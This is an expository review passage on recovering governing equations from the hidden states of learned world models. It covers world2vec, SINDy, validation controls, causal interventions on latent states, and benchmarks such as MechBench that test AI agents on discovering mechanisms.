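Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, turn the contrastive and Gaussian ideas into a practical world model. The encoder computes latent coordinates z from three successive observations. A dynamics model f̂ then gives their rate of change for an action a, such as the torque on a joint, and the model steps forward:

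z → z + Δt f̂(z, a).

Training repeats this for K steps and minimises the average squared distance between the predicted coordinates and those the encoder computes from the later observations. Either contrastive learning or LeJEPA provides a penalty against collapse. For control, f̂ is an ordinary neural network. To obtain an equation, Schmidt and colleagues replace it with a SINDy model, dz/dt = Ξθ(z), with a polynomial library θ(z) and an L1 penalty.

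Three measures assess the result without the true states:

- **Consistency** compares networks trained from different random weights. It is the R² of the best affine map from one network's latent coordinates to another's.
- **Latent rollout consistency** compares the coordinates predicted some time ahead with those encoded from what actually happened. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, define it so that 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse.
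- **Equivariance accuracy** is a retrieval test. It is the share of predictions that are closer to the correct future observation than to any of 512 others, so guessing would score about 0.2%.

The retrieval test guards against an encoder that has nearly collapsed, whose future coordinates are easy to predict because they hardly differ.

Schmidt and colleagues compared world2vec with three other world models on images of a pendulum, a two-jointed arm (Reacher) and a pole balanced on a cart (CartPole). DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing observations, TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstruction, and LeWM extends LeJEPA to control without using rewards. The table gives the three measures in percent, averaged over the tasks, with predictions one second ahead. The maximum reward is 1,000.

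| | Parameters | Consistency | Rollout | Retrieval | Reward: Pendulum | Reward: Reacher | Reward: CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 17 million | 43.4 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 87.5 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 18 million | 99.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, Gaussian | 0.3 million | 96.9 | 96.1 | 67.9 | 434 | 570 | 221 |
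| world2vec, contrastive | 0.3 million | 95.5 | 97.7 | 70.7 | 826 | 895 | 232 |

World2vec's lead in prediction is large, but the comparison favours it. Its training and test episodes both used random actions, whereas DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 were trained on actions selected by their own policies. The LeWM used for Reacher was trained on a different data set. When Schmidt and colleagues trained LeWM on their own Reacher data, it scored 95.2% on rollouts and 85.6% on retrieval, which would raise its averages in the table to about 32% and 29%.

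That version of LeWM still earned a reward of only 21, probably because planning took it into states that are rare under random actions. TD-MPC2 earned high rewards on all three tasks despite poor latent predictions. Reward is therefore a poor measure of whether a world model contains an accurate law, and accurate predictions on familiar data don't guarantee good control. World2vec failed on CartPole when given images but did well when given 50 mixed measurements instead.

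Training on long rollouts made the biggest difference. With the Gaussian penalty, lengthening the training rollouts from one step to 20 raised the CartPole rollout score from 0% to 86%. Predicting the rate of change also generally worked better than predicting the next state, as Versteeg and colleagues found in models of neural activity.

### Seventy-one chaotic systems behind a nonlinear mixture

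To test equation discovery, Schmidt and colleagues used 71 systems from dysts, the collection behind Kaptanoglu and colleagues' SINDy benchmark. Unlike in that benchmark, the method had no direct access to the state variables, only to 50 measurements that a random network produced by mixing them nonlinearly. Each system had 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps, and the SINDy library contained every polynomial term up to the system's known maximum degree. If the encoder found coordinates affinely related to the state variables, the library would contain every term needed to write the right law.

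They also added noise to the true state at every step, at levels from 0 to 1. At level 1, the noise added over one typical period would accumulate to a spread as wide as the attractor if the dynamics didn't counteract it. The table gives the median R² for recovering the true state with an affine map.

| Dynamics model | No noise | Noise level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | about 0.4 | about 0.8 |
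| SINDy | about 0.7 | 0.97 |
| Neural network | about 0.8 | 0.98 |

We would expect this from the contrastive theorem, and the SINDy version did almost as well using polynomials instead of a neural network. The result is impressive across so many systems, though most natural systems don't receive strong, uniform noise in every variable. Noise also makes the future less predictable, so the rollout score fell as the coordinates improved. At high noise, Schmidt and colleagues instead compared the learned law's rollouts with the true system's after an affine alignment, and the median agreement over 50 steps approached 100%.

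They show the recovered equation for only one system, SprottA, and don't report how many of the 71 laws had the right terms. They chose SprottA from the ten systems with the best SINDy rollout scores because its coefficients agreed most closely across three training runs, so it is likely one of the most favourable cases.

The displayed equation also needed the true states. Schmidt and colleagues fitted an affine map from the latent coordinates to the true ones, used it to rewrite the equation, and then removed coefficients below 0.1. SprottA's textbook law is

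dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −x + yz,  dz/dt = 1 − y².

The equations use five of the 30 coefficients in a quadratic library. In a typical affine mixture of x, y and z, most of the 30 would be nonzero, so the short form depends on both the alignment and the learned law. Alignment is a fair way to check a method on a known system, but it is impossible for an unknown one.

### Comparing laws without the true states

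A researcher can compare training runs without the true states. Suppose one run yields dz/dt = −z² and another yields du/dt = −0.5u² + u − 0.5. If regression on the same observations gives u = 2z + 1, substitution turns the second law into the first. Schmidt and colleagues made this comparison with whole coefficient matrices when they chose SprottA, so the choice didn't depend on the true states.

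The rule for converting the polynomial terms comes from DYSCO, which Muratore and Mathis (2026) present in *Extracting governing equations from latent dynamics via multi-view contrastive learning*. World2vec's SINDy version also builds on DYSCO, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest adding DYSCO's unsupervised symbolic regression in future work.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that the coordinates are right, because networks with the same design can make the same mistake in every run. At noise level 1, even the models that predict no change had a consistency of about 0.99, but their median recovery of the true state was only about 0.8.

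If there is good reason to think that the latent coordinates are an affine transformation of the true states, the divergence can sometimes reveal more, because affine transformations don't change it. For SprottA the divergence equals z, so someone with only a correct latent law could calculate z. The rate of change of z would then give y², and x equals yz − dy/dt. This recovers all three textbook variables, apart from a shared sign for x and y. The same approach fails for the Lorenz system because its divergence is constant.

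## Testing whether a recovered equation is the one the network uses (from 2025)

A latent equation can fit a network's hidden states closely without revealing much about how the network makes its predictions. One reason is that a flexible encoder can transform the same trajectories to fit any of several laws. The quantities in the equation may also be by-products. For example, Liao and Cao's probe read energy perfectly from a network, but changing that energy hardly affected the network's predictions.

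Even when the variables are known, the equation that fits best may not be the right law. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives examples from AI agents that fit formulas to scientific data. On a nuclear-physics task, the agent with the best fit had added a second resonance that the data don't contain. On an optics task, another agent recovered the whole hidden law but scored below the reference on numerical accuracy. *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that such mismatches are normal for data with many variables, because many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same relationships over the range the data cover.

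### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What it can rule out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts on held-out trajectories | An equation that fits only its own training samples, or whose small errors build up | A wrong law that agrees with the right one wherever the data go |
| New starting points | A law that holds only in the recorded region | A law in quantities that the network doesn't use |
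| Repeated training runs | An equation that depends on the network's random initial weights | A mistake that every run makes |
| Untrained, shuffled or altered controls | An equation that the method would find in almost any network | A learned by-product |
| Interventions on the hidden state | Quantities that don't affect what the network does next, and laws that predict the wrong response | A different law with the same response to the changes tried |

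The order is only rough. An equation can pass an intervention test near the recorded states and then fail from a distant starting point.

To test whether an equation describes a network, we should compare its rollouts with the network's own, including the network's mistakes. We would compare them with the real system if we were looking for a law of nature. If a network's simulated pendulum slowly gains energy, the textbook sine law will predict the real pendulum better than the simulated one.

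When someone else trained the network, researchers often have only one set of weights and can't repeat the training. They can still repeat the extraction with different random starts and samples. This tests whether the equation depends on those choices, but not whether another network trained on the same task would follow it. Runs can also agree closely on coordinates that are partly wrong, as the world2vec consistency scores showed.

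### Untrained and shuffled networks

A network with random weights is a useful control because its hidden states can carry a lot of information about the input before it has learned anything. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) searched for energy in six untrained copies of the world model DreamerV3. The best match in each copy had a correlation with the true energy that ranged from 0.17 to 0.91 across the copies, and four of the six passed the threshold of 0.7 that Bao had carried over from earlier experiments. A flexible formula can calculate a pendulum's energy from any hidden state that retains the pendulum's angle and velocity, so a correlation of 0.9 is not evidence of learning here.

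Shuffling the hidden states in time removes any law of motion but keeps the same set of values. The shuffled data won't necessarily score zero, however. Suppose a coordinate z has mean m and variance s², and we calculate its changes after shuffling. The next value is then unrelated to the present one, so the best prediction of the change is

Δz = m − z.

This looks like a law of decay towards the mean. The formula explains s² of the changes' total variance of 2s², so its R² is 0.5 even though the data have no dynamics. An R² of 0.6 for an equation fitted to the real changes would therefore be much less impressive than it sounds. Fitting the next value instead of the change avoids the problem, because the R² on shuffled data should then be close to zero.

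Neither control can show that the network uses what it has learned. For that, we have to change the hidden state.

### An intervention on a two-variable law

Suppose a recurrent network runs in continuous time and produces a sine wave. An autoencoder with encoder φ and decoder ψ reduces its hidden vector h to two latent coordinates, x and y. Every recorded state lies on the circle x² + y² = 1, and the output is proportional to y. A researcher has proposed the latent equation

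dx/dt = x − y − x(x² + y²),  dy/dt = x + y − y(x² + y²).

On the circle, this is the same as the simpler law dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x, which only rotates the state, so it is impossible to tell the two apart from the recorded trajectories.

To move the latent state from z to a new point z*, the researcher replaces h with

h + ψ(z*) − ψ(z).

This does not change anything the two coordinates don't describe. The encoder may not map the new vector exactly to z*, so its output needs checking before the network continues running.

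The safest first test is to move the state along the circle, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), because the network often visits both points. Both laws predict that the output will then run a quarter of a cycle ahead. If the output continues unchanged, then x and y don't control it, and neither law describes how the network produces the wave. The network may keep a second copy of the state elsewhere in h and restore the old values from it, in which case x and y would jump back almost at once.

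The second move is off the circle, from (1, 0) to (2, 0). Under the proposed law, the state turns at 1 radian per unit of time, while its distance r from the origin obeys dr/dt = r − r³. The solution is

r(t) = 1/√(1 − ¾e^(−2t)).

The two laws now predict different paths:

| Time | Proposed law | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.00, 0.00) | (2.00, 0.00) |
| 0.5 | (1.03, 0.56) | (1.76, 0.96) |
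| 1 | (0.57, 0.89) | (1.08, 1.68) |
| 2 | (−0.42, 0.92) | (−0.83, 1.82) |

If the state is near (1.08, 1.68) after one unit of time, the proposed law is wrong. It is also wrong if the state returns to the circle a quarter of a turn late, because the law has the state rotate at the same speed at every distance from the center. The researcher should decide how large an error counts as a failure before running the network, because a bad result is easy to excuse afterwards.

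A failure at radius 2 could also occur because the new hidden vector is so unlike the hidden vectors from training that the network behaves erratically. A smaller move reduces this risk. From radius 1.1, the proposed law predicts that the excess of 0.1 will shrink to about 0.012 after one unit of time. Very near the circle, the excess decays at a rate of 2. This rate is the same in all smooth coordinates, so the network's decay rate can be compared with the law's even if x and y are distorted versions of the natural variables.

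Small moves are less decisive, though, because the law dr/dt = 2(1 − r) has the same decay rate near the circle as the proposed one. Only a larger move would distinguish them. Starting from radius 2, the radius after one unit of time is 1.14 under this law and 1.05 under the proposed one. A sensible experiment uses moves of several sizes and directions, and includes random changes to h of the same size to show how the network responds to disturbance in general.

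### Removing parts of the hidden state

Another kind of intervention removes information instead of changing it. Van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a transformer trained to read data points and write the formula that fits them. For each operator, such as sine or addition, they looked for a circuit, a small set of components responsible for writing that operator. They removed a component by replacing its activations, for example with their average over 1,000 equations.

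They judged each circuit by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if the network still writes the operator when they remove everything else, complete if the network fails when they remove the circuit, and minimal if every component in it is necessary. They also report that probes mainly picked up features that correlate with the operator without causing the network to write it.

The same criteria would work for a latent equation. In the sine-wave network, a researcher could hold everything in h except x and y at its average value and check that the wave continues. Holding only x and y at their averages should stop the wave. If it continues in both cases, the network has another way of producing it, and the equation describes at most one of two mechanisms.

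A circuit can also outperform the whole network. With only one 50-component circuit left intact, the network correctly put a logarithm first 66% of the time, compared with 31% for the whole network. Something in the rest of the network interferes with that circuit, and a description that leaves out the interference doesn't predict what the whole network will do.

### Correcting a world model's energy

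Bao's study goes beyond measuring correlations by changing the hidden state of a trained world model. It concerns a conserved quantity, which is less than a full governing equation but easier to test. Bao trained three 13.5-million-parameter DreamerV3 models on video of a frictionless pendulum, then froze their weights. The training data contained no values for angle, velocity or energy.

The search used the 12 directions in which the recurrent state varied most. From these 12 coordinates it built all 1,819 products up to fourth degree and looked for the weighted sum C with the lowest value of

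(average variance of C within a trajectory) / (total variance of C).

The ratio is zero for a quantity that stays constant during each swing but differs between swings. Dividing by the total variance excludes quantities that are constant everywhere. Both the energy E and its square E² pass this test. To choose among the best candidates, Bao also required the model's motion to be roughly B∇C, where B is an antisymmetric matrix. This term is the energy-conserving part of the port-Hamiltonian form, and it always points along the level sets of C. The extra condition mostly made the three models' results more alike, since selecting by the ratio alone recovered energy nearly as well.

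The quantities recovered from the trained models had correlations of 0.967, 0.973 and 0.975 with the true energy. The best untrained model reached 0.908, which is not much lower, so the narrow range of the trained models' correlations is better evidence of learning than their size.

As a further control, Bao trained three matching models on a lightly damped pendulum, which always comes to rest in the same position. A continuous quantity that is conserved along every trajectory must therefore have the same value everywhere, so the search has no meaningful conserved quantity to find. On held-out data, the best candidate's ratio was at least 0.98 in every damped model and at most 0.012 in every frictionless one, so the method doesn't produce a conserved quantity from every trained network.

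Finally, Bao let the frictionless models predict 50 steps without seeing new frames. C slowly drifted away from its starting value C₀, so at each step Bao moved the latent state z back towards it:

z → z − α(C(z) − C₀)∇C/|∇C|².

With the largest α, 0.4, each correction removes roughly 40% of the drift.

| Correction | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Recovered quantity, three frictionless models | −2.9%, −3.3%, −3.5% |
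| Random polynomials, same models (60 tests) | +53.9% (median) |
| Recovered quantity, damped models | +0.5% |

The improvement was small but appeared in all three models. Bao fitted C and tested the correction on the same 52 trajectories, so the true effect may be smaller. In one of the models, seven of the 20 random polynomials also reduced the error, the best by 21.9%, compared with 2.9% for the recovered quantity. Bao doesn't know why this model was different.

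The comparison with random polynomials is also a weaker test than it looks. A random polynomial normally changes during a swing, so holding it constant forces the state off its path, whereas C hardly changes and needs only tiny corrections. Bao matched the polynomials in norm, but this doesn't make the edits equally large, because multiplying a polynomial by a constant leaves the correction unchanged. Random edits of the same size as those used for C would have been a better control.

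The experiment shows that the directions along which C changes affect later frames, but not that the model stores energy as a separate variable. Raising a pendulum's energy means changing its angle or velocity, which would alter the frames in any case. The correction can put the simulated pendulum back on the right loop of states, but not at the right point on the loop, so it leaves errors in timing.

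The frictionless sine law conserves energy exactly, but C drifts under the network's own update. An equation governing this network would have to reproduce that drift, which would make it a worse law for the pendulum.

### Regularities and mechanisms in MechBench

An equation can match everything we observe without describing how the observations come about. Vafa and colleagues illustrated this by contrasting Kepler with Newton. MechBench, from the Tsinghua group behind SRHarness, tests AI agents on this distinction. According to 机器之心, its 512 problems come from 16 families of real mechanisms in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The group altered the mechanisms so that agents couldn't recite textbook answers.

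An agent sees observations and some scientific background, and must submit both the regularity in the observations and the mechanism behind it. The benchmark checks the mechanism by using it to calculate an internal quantity, such as a planet's acceleration, that the regularity alone doesn't determine. The group also removed problems where it found another plausible mechanism that would produce the same observations.

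The coding agent Codex had these results on a core set of 80 problems:

| Model running Codex | Regularity recovered | Mechanism recovered | Mechanism wrong when the regularity was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.00% | 13.75% | 64.29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.50% | 47.50% | 43.10% |

These figures are the group's own measurements, as reported in a press article, but they are consistent with one another. For GPT-6 Astra, they correspond to 58 correct regularities and 38 correct mechanisms, with both correct on 33 problems. On the other five problems where the agent found the mechanism, it got the regularity wrong, although a mechanism should imply its regularity. Some of the errors therefore probably come from the algebra needed to derive the regularity from the mechanism, not from a failure to understand the system.

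When the group gave the agent the correct regularity, the GPT-5.6 Sol version recovered 45% of the mechanisms in the core set. The article stresses that this is below half, but it is also more than three times the original rate, so much of the difficulty evidently lay in finding the regularity.

The group's screening for rival mechanisms deserves more attention than the scores. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) audited another discovery benchmark by checking whether 65 permitted experiments could separate the right answer from the alternatives that scored lower. In one simulated world, an agent could lose marks for a good answer. Full marks required naming a "fractional operator" instead of an ordinary power law, but no experiment could distinguish the two beyond the noise. The marking scheme also described the force as decaying more slowly than usual, when it decayed faster in the simulation.

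MechBench tests agents on external data, not on the hidden states of a network, so it provides no evidence about equations recovered from networks. But its method of checking would be easier to apply to a network. A researcher can record and overwrite every internal value of a network, but often can't measure the internal quantities of a natural system. With those values, the researcher can distinguish two mechanisms that produce identical outputs but use different intermediate values.

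### Whether an approximate equation explains anything

Suppose a network has learned the motion of a pendulum with g/L = 1 for swings of every size, but the researcher records only small swings and recovers θ″ = −θ. For a swing of 0.2 radians, this law gives the period to within 0.3%. But it predicts that a pendulum released from rest at 2 radians will reach the bottom after 1.57 units of time, when the pendulum is actually still 0.83 radians from the bottom. The true time is 2.09.

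On a strict view, the researcher has not found the mechanism. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated worlds, counts a mechanism as recovered only if the law's form matches the true one. It classes an accurate law of the wrong form as a "predictive alternative". The argument for strictness is that people want an explanation partly to predict new cases. Nothing in the linear law shows where it stops working, and someone who used it to predict a pendulum that goes over the top would be badly wrong.

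The other view is that this standard would disqualify most of physics. The sine law leaves out friction, and Newton's law of gravitation predicts Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, but both explain a great deal. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) treats scientific laws as mechanisms with exceptionally broad scope, which makes scope a matter of degree. An equation with a stated range and a known error can then explain behavior within that range. For example, Sussillo and Barak's linear laws around fixed points explain how a network holds a memory, though they apply only near those points.

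This second view seems more reasonable for networks. We expect one law to cover a pendulum's small and large swings because we think nature works that way, but training doesn't guarantee that a network does. A network could handle small swings with one set of units and large swings with another. Two local equations would then describe the network correctly, and a single formula would be misleading.

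The kind of region an equation covers still matters. The linear pendulum law is nearly right for every small displacement from rest, in angle or in velocity, and its error shrinks as the swing gets smaller. The rotation-only law for the sine-wave network is perfect on the circle but wrong about any move off it, however small, because it predicts that the state will never return to the circle. The pendulum law is therefore a good local explanation, while the rotation law only summarises the recorded path. We can't tell this from how well each law fits, because the rotation law fits better.
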